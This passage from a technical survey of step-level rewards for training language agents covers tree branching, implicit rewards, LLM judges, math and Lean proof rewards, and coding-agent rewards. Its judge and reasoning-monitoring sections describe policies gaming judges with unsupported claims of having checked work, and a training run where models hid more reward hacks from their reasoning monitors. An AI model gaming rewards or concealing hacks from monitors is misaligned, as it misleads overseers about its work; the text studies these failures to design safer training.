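If attempts don't happen to share states, a designer can make them do so by returning to an earlier point and trying something else. The difficulty is cost, since a 50-turn attempt has 50 places to branch. TreeHCA, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, chooses the places with *hindsight credit assignment*, an idea from 2019 that asks how much more common an action is among successes than it is overall:

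$$\rho = \frac{P(u \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(u \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h, u)}{V(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $u$ is the action, $V(h)$ is the chance of success from $h$, and $Q(h,u)$ is the chance of success after taking $u$ from $h$. The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the agent in the Curious example has just learned the name Britney Spears. Half the time it searches for her birthplace, and then it succeeds in 90% of cases. The other half it answers at once and succeeds in 40%. Its overall success rate is 65%. Searches make up 69% of the successes (0.45/0.65) but only 50% of the attempts, and dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 1.38. This equals the success rate after searching divided by the overall success rate (0.9/0.65). For answering at once, the ratio is 0.62. A ratio below 1 means the action lowered the chance of success, and the state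 before it is a promising place to branch.

The true ratio is unknown during training, so TreeHCA estimates it from the reference answer. The logarithm of the estimate is the rise in the answer's average log-probability over the turn, the same measurement that IGPO uses as a reward. For the larger Qwen3 models, the procedure is:

1. The policy makes ten complete attempts at a question.
2. A program scores every turn and picks the six with the lowest scores. Turns that lowered the log-probability by more than 0.14 come first, and random turns fill any places left over.
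3. At the state before each chosen turn, the policy tries two alternative turns, and both run far enough to return search results.
4. The program picks one of the two at random, with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio, and the policy continues from there to the end. The original attempt stays in the tree.
5. After a second round of branching, the results at the ends of the branches pass back up the tree, so that each turn's advantage is a weighted average of the advantages of the turns that follow it.

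Mukherjee and colleagues show one such branch. The question asks which team the basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. After three searches, the agent had passages that mentioned several Finals series but didn't clearly name the Miami Heat's opponent in 2012. In one continuation, the agent answered "San Antonio Spurs" and scored 0. In the other, it searched for the opponent, found the Oklahoma City Thunder and scored 1. Everything before the branch is identical, so the difference in score can only come from what happened after it.

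### Correcting for the choice of branch

TreeHCA prefers promising alternatives, so a plain average over the branches would make the earlier turns look better than they are. It therefore weights each branch by $1/\rho$. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two actions, with estimated ratios in the proportion 1 to 3. A procedure that favours high scores picks them 25% and 75% of the time. If the first leads to an advantage of −1 and the second to +1, the plain average is +0.5, although the policy's own average is 0. The inverse weights are 2 and 2/3, and they restore the right answer:

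$$0.25 \times 2 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (+1) = -0.5 + 0.5 = 0$$

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this correction is exact for an alternative chosen in this way. The finished tree is different because it also keeps the original turn, which often became a branching point because it scored badly. Suppose the original has a ratio of 0.5 and leads to −1, while the alternative has a ratio of 1.5 and leads to +1. The original then gets a normalised weight of 0.75 and the alternative 0.25, so the turn before the branch gets −0.5. In the Howard example, a weighting like this would penalize the search that led up to the branch, although one of its two continuations succeeded. The paper distinguishes the rule for the tree from the exact result, and relies on experiments to support the rule.

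Those experiments show modest gains. On four multi-hop question sets, TreeHCA averaged 48.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 50.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. AT²PO, a tree method that branches where the policy is most uncertain, reached 47.6% and 48.4%. Published GRPO results for the same models were 46.0% and 48.0%. Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the two parts of their method separately, on HotpotQA with the smaller model and one seed:

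| Where to branch | How to assign credit | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest hindsight scores | TreeHCA | 51.8 |
| Highest uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.2 |
| Highest uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.8 |
| Lowest hindsight scores | AT²PO | 49.6 |
| Random | TreeHCA | 49.0 |
| No branching | Same credit for the whole attempt | 47.5 |

Across three seeds, TreeHCA's HotpotQA score with this model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The third row is still useful outside question answering because AT²PO's branching and credit rules use the policy's own uncertainty and the final results, without a reference answer. Together, these rules came within 1 point of the full method. A coding agent with good tests but no reference patch could use that version. TreeHCA needs a reference answer and was tested only on question answering.

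Training the smaller model with TreeHCA took 34.4 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, 9% longer than with AT²PO. For the larger model, TreeHCA took 11% longer. These percentages leave out the time that branching itself takes, since both methods branch. Search tasks are also a favourable case, because a search history is easier to restore than a software container or a browser. Branching is failing if nearly all the branches from a state end in the same result, because the extra runs then provide no information about the choice.

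### Reading credit from probability ratios

The hindsight ratio compares two probabilities of the same action, and a designer can train a model to supply one of them. Tao and colleagues credit Yuan and colleagues with deriving this kind of *implicit* step reward in 2024. The designer starts with two copies of a model, freezes one as the reference, and trains the other on complete attempts labelled only as successes or failures. The score of an attempt $y$ at a task $x$ is

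$$R_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the trained copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen one and $\beta$ a constant that sets the scale. Training raises this score for successes and lowers it for failures. Because the log-probability of an attempt is a sum over its tokens, the score splits into steps without any step labels:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

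With $\beta = 1$, an action whose probability is 0.2 under the reference and 0.4 under the trained copy gets a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$, and one whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.15 gets −0.69. For an agent, the sum covers only its own tokens, because the environment's replies have the same probability under both copies.

The connection with hindsight credit explains why this might work. If the trained copy learned only to imitate the reference model's successful attempts, and did so perfectly, it would give each action its probability among those attempts, and the ratio would be exactly $Q/V$. In practice the data are limited, and a model that learns to tell successes from failures may learn their style. If successful attempts in the training data tend to begin with a written plan, writing a plan will earn a reward whether or not it helps.

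HCAPO, another method that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, needs no extra training. The policy scores each recorded action again with the successful outcome in view, and the method divides that score by the average for the attempt and caps the result. On seven question sets with a 3-billion-parameter model, HCAPO scored 44.3%, compared with 43.3% for GiGPO and 44.9% for TreeHCA. Scoring in hindsight can mislead, though. In the Curious example, the third search, for McComb's location, served no purpose, but a model given the answer "McComb" would probably score that query highly.

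Implicit rewards require running two models over every attempt, which takes much less compute than running new branches. They also go out of date, because the scoring model learned from an earlier policy's attempts and its ratios may be uninformative for actions that policy never took. Zhang treats policy ratios as proxies for credit until someone checks them against continuations from the same state. One early warning is that the total score no longer separates new successes from new failures on the same task. Another is that long responses get large rewards, which can happen because the total adds a term for each token.

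### Asking a model to score the step

All these methods learn from final results, so none of them works if the final result is hard to check or almost always the same. Even then, a *judge*, a language model that reads the task, the history and the agent's latest turn, can score a step. Its instructions usually include a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. For the market report, the rubric might award 0.4 for a query about something the agent doesn't yet know, 0.3 for opening a primary source and 0.3 for following up a contradiction. Specific criteria like these are easier to audit than a single rating from 1 to 10, because a person can see which of them the judge got wrong.

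A process reward model does the same job after training on labeled examples. The labels can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the results of continuing a partial solution many times, as is common in mathematics. Training takes more work at the start, but a small trained model can then replace a large judge. A judge with a rubric is easier to move to another task, since the designer can rewrite the instructions instead of collecting the new labels a trained model would need.

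How the scores are used in training matters as much as their quality. If each step earns up to 1 point and the points are added up, an attempt with 30 mediocre steps at 0.5 earns 15, while one that finishes in 10 good steps at 0.9 earns 9. To avoid this, the judge can estimate how likely the agent is to finish from its current state, and each step can earn the change in that estimate, which then serves as a potential. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the three steps between them earn 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and extra steps that make no progress add nothing. The conditions from potential-based shaping still apply, including a final potential of zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is as dangerous with a judge as with any other step reward, because a judge rarely gives two failed attempts the same total.

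Judging every turn takes many tokens because the history grows with each one. Zhang cites one software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the turns are equally long and the judge rereads the whole history at each one, it reads about 4.3 million tokens per attempt. An update with 128 attempts, the number Feng and colleagues used, would then take about 545 million tokens. Storing the processed history between calls removes most of the repeated work. The designer can also have the judge score all the steps in one reading, which takes about 17 million tokens per update, but the judge's input then includes the end of the attempt, and it may give good steps lower scores because the attempt failed.

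### How accurate a judge has to be

A judge's overall accuracy can be high while most of its penalties are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are serious errors, and that the judge flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 acceptable steps. It classifies 895 steps correctly, or 89.5%. But 95 of the 135 steps it flags, or 70%, are acceptable, so an agent trained on these penalties would mostly learn to avoid acceptable steps.

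The judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested whether GPT-4o, given only a simple prompt, could detect reward hacking by a coding agent during the training of a frontier model. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, because the agent often wrote out its plan to get around the task. Cheating is easier to define than a merely unhelpful step, so this result doesn't show that the same judge could rank ordinary steps.

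Zhang's survey recommends calibrating the judge for a new task against interventions or continuations. A designer can take 100 steps from real attempts, estimate each step's effect by restoring the state and trying an alternative, and compare these effects with the differences between the judge's scores for the two actions. With ten runs per action, the estimate for a single step can have a standard error of about 0.22, so the test shows whether the judge is right on average but provides little information about any one step.

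In experiments by Liu and colleagues, moderate random noise in the step scores removed the whole benefit of the step rewards. A judge's errors are probably more harmful than that noise, because random errors partly cancel over many attempts, while a judge that always overrates confident writing pushes every update toward it.

### How a policy learns to raise the judge's score

Training also changes which errors matter. Suppose a rubric gives 0.3 points to an agent that verifies its result, and the judge reads only the agent's messages. Of four failed attempts, two include the sentence "I have checked the result and it is correct", though neither agent checked anything. Their scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update makes the sentence more likely. Making the unsupported claim is easier than doing a real check, which would earn the same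 0.3 but takes another turn and may reveal a problem the agent then has to fix.

The policy can learn this behaviour if it occasionally produces the sentence by chance. No one has to design the behaviour, and the policy doesn't need to represent the judge. A judge that was accurate on the untrained policy's steps can therefore become inaccurate during training, as the policy produces more of the steps that the judge overrates.

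The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting the judge is a judge score that keeps rising while a separate measure of success stays flat or falls, as in the WebShop runs that Liu and colleagues trained only on step rewards. If the task has no separate measure, a second judge from a different model family can score a sample of attempts without influencing training. The two judges will disagree more over time if the policy is exploiting the first, although the same confident phrases may inflate both judges' scores. Reading the highest-scoring steps every few hundred updates takes little time and catches phrases like the one above.

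Giving the judge better evidence helps more than warning it about tricks. The judge can read the command that ran, the output and the files that changed. The rubric can also require a test run in the log before the judge awards points for checking, so an agent earns none of those points for only claiming that it checked its work.

### Rewarding what a step does, not what it says

An agent's turn usually contains reasoning, then an action, then the environment's response. Since reasoning often reveals cheating, a designer may want to penalize an agent whenever it writes about taking a shortcut. A passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, suggests how this can go wrong. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production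 model, including Gemini 4.

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, the model cheated somewhat more by the end, with 126 hacks for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

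In a comparable run, the scorer could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the rate of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop using such wording in the other run, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

In practice, the judge for a step reward should score the action and its result without seeing the agent's reasoning. The policy update will still change the reasoning, because the advantage applies to every token in the turn, but the wording of the reasoning earns no reward by itself. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert the developers to hacks, as long as its verdicts never enter the reward. The developers can then fix the test or rubric that rewarded the hack. Penalizing flagged attempts would put pressure on the reasoning again, since an agent could avoid the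 penalty by hacking without mentioning it.

Rewards based on the probability of a gold answer can have a similar problem even without a judge. If the model computes that probability from text that includes the agent's reasoning, an agent that writes down a lucky guess raises the probability and earns credit as if it had found the answer. Computing the probability from only the question and the tool outputs prevents this.

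## Mathematics

A mathematics problem with a numerical answer shares two properties with question answering. A program can check the answer, and a partial solution is only text, so the model can finish it many times without risk. The steps are harder to reward than the answer because no program can check most sentences in an informal solution, and nothing marks where one step ends and the next begins.

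Rewards based on the probability of a gold answer, such as IGPO's, need little change. The designer only has to choose where in the solution to measure that probability. But the safeguard against rewarding lucky guesses, which is to calculate the probability from tool outputs alone, doesn't work for a model that solves problems without tools, so such a model earns the credit early if it guesses the right number early.

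### Estimating a step's value from continuations

Suppose a model has to work out the price of a 50-dollar coat after a 20% discount and then a 10% tax. The right answer is 44 dollars. Partway through, the model writes that the discount and the tax together take 10% off, which would give 45. To find out how much harm that sentence did, the designer has the model continue eight times from the text before it and eight times from the text after it. Six of the first eight continuations reach 44. Only two of the second eight do, because they notice the mistake. The estimated value of each position is the share of continuations that succeed, and the credit for the step is the change:

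$$\hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}} = \frac{2}{8} - \frac{6}{8} = -0.5$$

With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of this difference is about 0.22, so the sentence probably did harm. Measuring a smaller effect, such as 0.1, with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 150 continuations on each side. The estimate also depends on the model that writes the continuations, because a stronger model would correct the mistake more often and make the same sentence look less harmful.

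Two earlier methods used such estimates differently. Math-Shepherd (2024) turned them into training labels. According to Zhang, it marked a step as correct if enough of the continuations reached the right answer, then trained a process reward model on these labels. The sentence about the coat would be labelled wrong with a threshold of one half, but correct with one quarter. VinePPO (2025) skipped the reward model and used the estimates during training in place of PPO's critic. It improved on its own PPO baselines on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

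VinePPO avoids a critic's errors but takes much more computation. A solution with 20 steps and eight continuations per step needs 160 extra continuations, and a training update covers many solutions. Zhang also cites a 2026 finding that feeding a model's text back to it does not exactly reproduce the state it was in when it wrote the text, which adds noise to credit for single tokens.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that takes less compute, with the aim of discouraging pointless reasoning. The method, VSRM, cuts a solution at sentences containing words such as "wait", "however" or "thus", with a minimum distance between cuts. At each cut, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, several times. The reward for a step is the change in the share of correct answers. This share estimates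 nearly the same quantity that IGPO calculates from token probabilities, except that an answer checker can accept both 1/2 and 0.5.

Most steps leave the share unchanged. Like TRACE, VSRM therefore looks ahead. It gives such a step a discounted part of the next clear change, if one follows soon enough. For example, if a step changes nothing and the next one raises the share by 0.5, a discount factor of 0.8 gives the first step 0.4.

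Yue and colleagues compared several versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same number of training steps for each. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 9,127 |
| PPO without step rewards | 46.0 | 7,675 |
| VSRM without the look-ahead | 45.5 | 5,820 |
| VSRM | 46.2 | 4,502 |

The step reward made solutions 41% shorter than PPO alone did and barely changed accuracy. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that step rewards produce a better solver. VSRM also used more computation per training step, because it generated extra answers at every cut. Solutions were shorter with the look-ahead, which is a little surprising because it gives credit to steps that changed nothing and so could have encouraged padding. Adding an explicit length penalty to the outcome reward did not help further, as solutions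 averaged 5,004 tokens and accuracy fell to 45.3%.

### Summed scores and the weakest step

Adding up a process reward model's step scores encourages padding, as it does with a judge's scores, and can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. For example, a correct solution with three steps that score 0.9 each totals 2.7, while a wrong solution with four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 totals 2.9. If the wrong solution also includes five harmless sentences that restate the problem and score 0.9 each, its total rises to 7.4.

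PURE, a method from 2025 that Zhang's survey describes, replaces the sum with a minimum. The value of a position is the lowest score that the model can expect among the steps still to come:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'} \right]$$

From the start, the correct solution is now worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0.2, and no number of restatements can raise the 0.2.

The minimum suits mathematics because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. It suits agents less well because they can often undo a mistake. An agent that opens the wrong page and goes back has lost two turns, but under this rule the mistake would still set the value of every step up to it. The rule is also very sensitive to the reward model's worst errors. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to 5% of sound steps, a sound 20-step solution has a 64% chance of containing at least one such step. A policy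 could reduce that risk by writing fewer, longer steps, whether or not they are easier to check.

### Sub-goals with numerical answers

Some intermediate results are as easy to check as the final answer. *Milestones over Outcome* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compute the reward in a method called SGVR (Sub-Goal Verifiable Reward). The method starts from computer-generated geometry problems with formally verified proofs, and a program turns each statement in a proof into a question with a numerical answer. For example, the statement that segments AB and CD are equal becomes a question about the ratio of their lengths, with the answer 1. The model receives the problem and all the questions, ending with the original one, and its reward is the fraction it answers correctly.

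The method adds partial credit, much as S3-R1 does for supporting documents, but it still gives each attempt one number rather than assigning credit to individual steps.

Chen and colleagues trained two vision-language models on 256 such problems and compared three rewards. The published average for geometry includes measures of the sub-goals themselves, which the reward trains directly. The averages below leave those out and cover the ten outside benchmarks, six of them in geometry:

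| Reward | 7 billion parameters (%) | 3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| Final answer only | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| 1 if every sub-goal is right, otherwise 0 | 40.4 | 36.3 |
| Fraction of sub-goals that are right | 44.8 | 39.9 |

Rewarding the fraction of sub-goals met beat rewarding only the final answer by 5.2 points with the larger model and 2.2 with the smaller. Part of the 5.2-point gap comes from one benchmark, where training on final answers lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 42.6%. Without that benchmark, the gap is 3.9 points. The all-or-nothing reward uses the same sub-goals but did only slightly better than the final-answer reward with the larger model and worse with the smaller, so the benefit seems to come from partial credit.

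A further experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues hid a random share of the sub-goals during training, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 37.0% when training used all the sub-goals to 33.5% when it used only the final answer.

The method requires a person or program to break each problem into milestones in advance. This is easy for problems generated from proofs and much harder for problems written by people. The model never has to find the milestones itself, since they are in the question.

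### Formal proofs

Lean, a programming language for proofs, can check every step. A proof in Lean is typically a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which transforms what remains to be proved, and the software reports an error where a tactic fails. These checks could be used to reward each valid tactic, but that would also reward useless steps, because a model can keep deriving true facts that have nothing to do with the theorem. Continuation sampling instead measures whether a step makes the model more likely to finish the proof.

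*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) combines Lean's verdicts on individual tactics with the outcome of the whole proof. If a proof succeeds, each of its tactics scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

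In a group of four proofs with one success, the success rate is 0.25 and the credit works out as follows:

| Tactic | Score minus success rate | Total advantage on its first token |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Lean's check of an individual step therefore changes its advantage by only 0.05. The rest of the added credit again reflects whether the proof succeeded, but is concentrated on the choice of tactic. When all four proofs fail, valid tactics get −0.05 and the others get −0.1, so even the valid ones become slightly less likely.

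Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with several versions of this reward. They tested it on competition problems from MiniF2F and undergraduate problems from ProofNet. The table shows the percentage of problems the prover solved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
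| With tactic credit | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Tactic credit, same penalty for valid and invalid tactics | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Tactic credit on every token of the tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

Tactic credit scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than rewarding the finished proof here, and 0.4 to 1.0 points higher with a second prover. The gains are consistent in direction but small. ProofNet's test set has 186 problems, so 1.2 points is about two problems. The third row also weakens the case for Lean as a judge of steps, because the prover kept most of its gain on MiniF2F without any distinction between valid and invalid tactics, though it lost its gain on ProofNet. Spreading the credit over the whole tactic removed most of the benefit, so where the credit goes seems to matter about as much as what Lean reports.

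In an earlier attempt, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build finer rewards from Lean's feedback in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They did not get favourable results and went back to rewarding success or failure, plus a small reward for correct formatting. They instead used the feedback for revision, so their model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises the proof.

With 32 attempts per problem, one prover solved 63.1% of MiniF2F before further training, 65.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 68.4% after training with error messages. The first drafts of the model trained with error messages solved only 64.7%, slightly less than the model given ordinary training, so its advantage came from the chance to correct a proof. If a designer has a good step checker, letting the agent read the checker's output may help more than turning that output into a reward.

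### Deduction puzzles where step rewards failed

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Dhole and colleagues report a broader failure. In one of their two tasks, a model must work out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of statements, such as "two burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes". They removed a link from the chain in half of the puzzles, so the right answer to those is "Unknown". In the other task, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

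They tried many kinds of step reward, splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, or mixed the two. The scores came from a model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful learning signal with any of three models on either task, and the rewards that seemed plausible were "highly task-specific". For instance, a reward for the correct price of each dish has no obvious equivalent in the logic puzzles.

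The outcome reward alone failed as well. On the price puzzles, GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the puzzles. The remedy was to show the models what success looks like. For each puzzle, a method called ANCHOR adds one correct worked solution to the five attempts that the model generates. If those five all score 0 and the worked solution scores 1, GRPO's formula gives the solution an advantage of +2.24 and each failure −0.45, where otherwise all five would have had zero. The table gives accuracy on the price puzzles:

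| Training | Qwen3, 0.6 billion (%) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 3 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on easier puzzles first | 50.0 | 97.1 | 94.1 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 17.8 | 66.5 | 53.7 |
| ANCHOR | 60.6 | 99.3 | 65.7 |

For two of the models, the outcome reward did not work on puzzles with 15 dishes because they almost never produced a correct solution. Training them on puzzles with 5 dishes was enough to make it work, without any step reward.

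The negative result deserves some weight because Liu and colleagues tried so many designs. But they give no scores for the failed runs, so we can't tell whether any came close or whether poor scaling made them fail. The result also conflicts with SGVR, which also rewards matching intermediate values. This may be because the models had different starting points. Before training, the larger SGVR model already got half of the sub-goals right, and its questions specified which values to find. The models in the price puzzles had to choose their own steps for working through 15 dishes, some of them irrelevant, and solved almost none of the answerable puzzles.

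### Right answers and poor reasoning

Even when an outcome reward raises accuracy, the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this in two ways. For *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning:

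$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. To measure *sufficiency*, a second model reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. If it gives the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to follow without the question.

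Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, most of them outside ordinary mathematics, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. In an extreme case, another model's reasoning on one puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the instructions.

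Hard mathematics showed the opposite pattern. On the most difficult problems in the MATH collection, the same outcome reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because the model could not solve these problems without working through them, so the outcome reward favoured attempts with useful reasoning.

For the puzzles, Yu and colleagues added either measure to the reward as a second term. The reasoning improved on both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. There is therefore little reason to add such a term if only right answers matter, but it may be needed if people have to be able to check the reasoning. Both terms score the reasoning as a whole, not whether each step is true.

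Yu and colleagues print a solution from the MATH run that reaches the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area also happens to be 4.5. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks. Continuation sampling would probably miss the error too, because most continuations from the wrong triangle would still reach 4.5. Checking the corners as a sub-goal would catch it.

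## Coding agents

A coding agent writes or repairs software in a repository, the set of files that makes up a program. Automated tests can check what works after any edit, so a designer can measure more partway through the task than in a written mathematical solution. But the same tests usually determine both the step reward and the final score, and they can be wrong.

### The final check and the reference patch

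A typical training task has the same form as one in SWE-bench. The agent receives a repository and an issue, which is a written description of a bug, and its repair is scored by hidden tests. The repair must make the *fail-to-pass* tests pass and keep the *pass-to-pass* tests passing. The reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function gets the same reward as an empty patch.

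Each task also comes with a reference patch, the fix that the task's creators stored. This patch resembles the gold answer to a question, but the TRACE paper already questioned whether the patch's probability would measure progress. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) supports that doubt. It compares the stored fixes with 3,973 repairs that had passed their tests. Only 280 of the repairs (7%) matched, although each stored fix simply undid a planted bug.

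Most of the differences are harmless. Rajan ran 873 of the non-matching repairs alongside the reference, and 169 behaved differently on a case that the issue describes. A language model judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A reward for resembling the reference would therefore penalize many good repairs.

Tests avoid this problem only if they accept every correct repair, and many do not. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 2,001 tasks from a training collection called SWE-Gym. Two language models looked for test conditions that a correct repair might fail, then wrote such repairs and ran the tests on them. In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected a repair that the models considered a reasonable reading of the issue. One test, for example, relied on a private method that does not appear in the issue, so it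 checked for the reference patch more than for a working program.

These errors make training worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and again on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three seeds, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not produce this gain, although 74% of them had a faulty test. Those tasks contribute almost nothing to GRPO training because every attempt scores 0. The harm comes from tasks that the model sometimes solves, where the reward favours attempts that happen to guess an unstated detail.

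### SWE-MILE's two measures of progress

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent for finding the relevant files and for changing which tests pass, regardless of how closely its patch resembles the reference.

The *navigation potential* covers the first part. Every relevant file has an exposure score, which is 0 if the agent hasn't seen the file, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The potential $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ is the average score over the relevant files, which come from the reference patch or from labels in the dataset. The scores never fall, so reading a file twice earns nothing extra. A command that returns an error also earns nothing, because the program computes the scores from the output the agent saw rather than the commands it typed.

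The *verification potential* covers the tests:

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b > 0] - 0.5\, b$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and $b$ is the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 as soon as the agent breaks anything. Without it, breaking one of 200 tests would cost only 0.0025. The reward for a step is the change in the weighted sum

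$$\Phi = 0.05\, \Phi^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\, \Phi^{\text{veri}}$$

Suppose a bug involves two files, with 4 failing tests and 200 passing ones. The agent finds and reads both files, then makes three edits. The second edit fixes the last two failing tests but breaks 10 others. After this edit, $p = 1$ and $b = 10/200 = 0.05$, so the verification potential is $1 - 0.1 - 0.025 = 0.875$. The potential was 0.5 before the edit, so the reward is $0.2 \times 0.375 = 0.075$.

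| Step | $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ | $\Phi^{\text{veri}}$ | Reward | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search lists both files | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Read the first file | 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Read the second file | 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Edit fixes 2 tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| Edit fixes 2 tests, breaks 10 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Edit repairs the 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

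The last column adds a share of later rewards to each step, because a good edit depends on the searching before it. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, the credit is

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2 \sum_{u > t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

This raises the credit for the first search from 0.010 to 0.044. SWE-MILE also subtracts 0.25 from any step whose tool call has the wrong format. That penalty equals the total step rewards for the whole repair.

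The look-ahead only partly offsets the penalty for steps that temporarily make the code worse. Suppose a repair requires a rewrite that breaks half of the 200 tests, and the next edit restores them and fixes the bug. The rewrite receives −0.07 and the look-ahead adds back about 0.05, so the rewrite still ends with a credit of about −0.02, even though the repair required it.

### Combining step credit with the final result

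SWE-MILE adds the step credit to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's final reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, without dividing by a standard deviation. With 16 attempts and 4 successes, a success gets $1 - 3/15 = 0.80$ and a failure gets $0 - 4/15 = -0.27$. The first edit in the table would get $0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92$.

If another attempt makes the same edit and then gives up, the edit gets $-0.27 + 0.10 = -0.17$. Training still discourages the edit, but less than the rest of that attempt. If only one of the 16 attempts had succeeded, the outcome advantage of a failure would be −0.07 and the edit would get +0.03. SWE-MILE therefore reinforces partial repairs mainly on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed.

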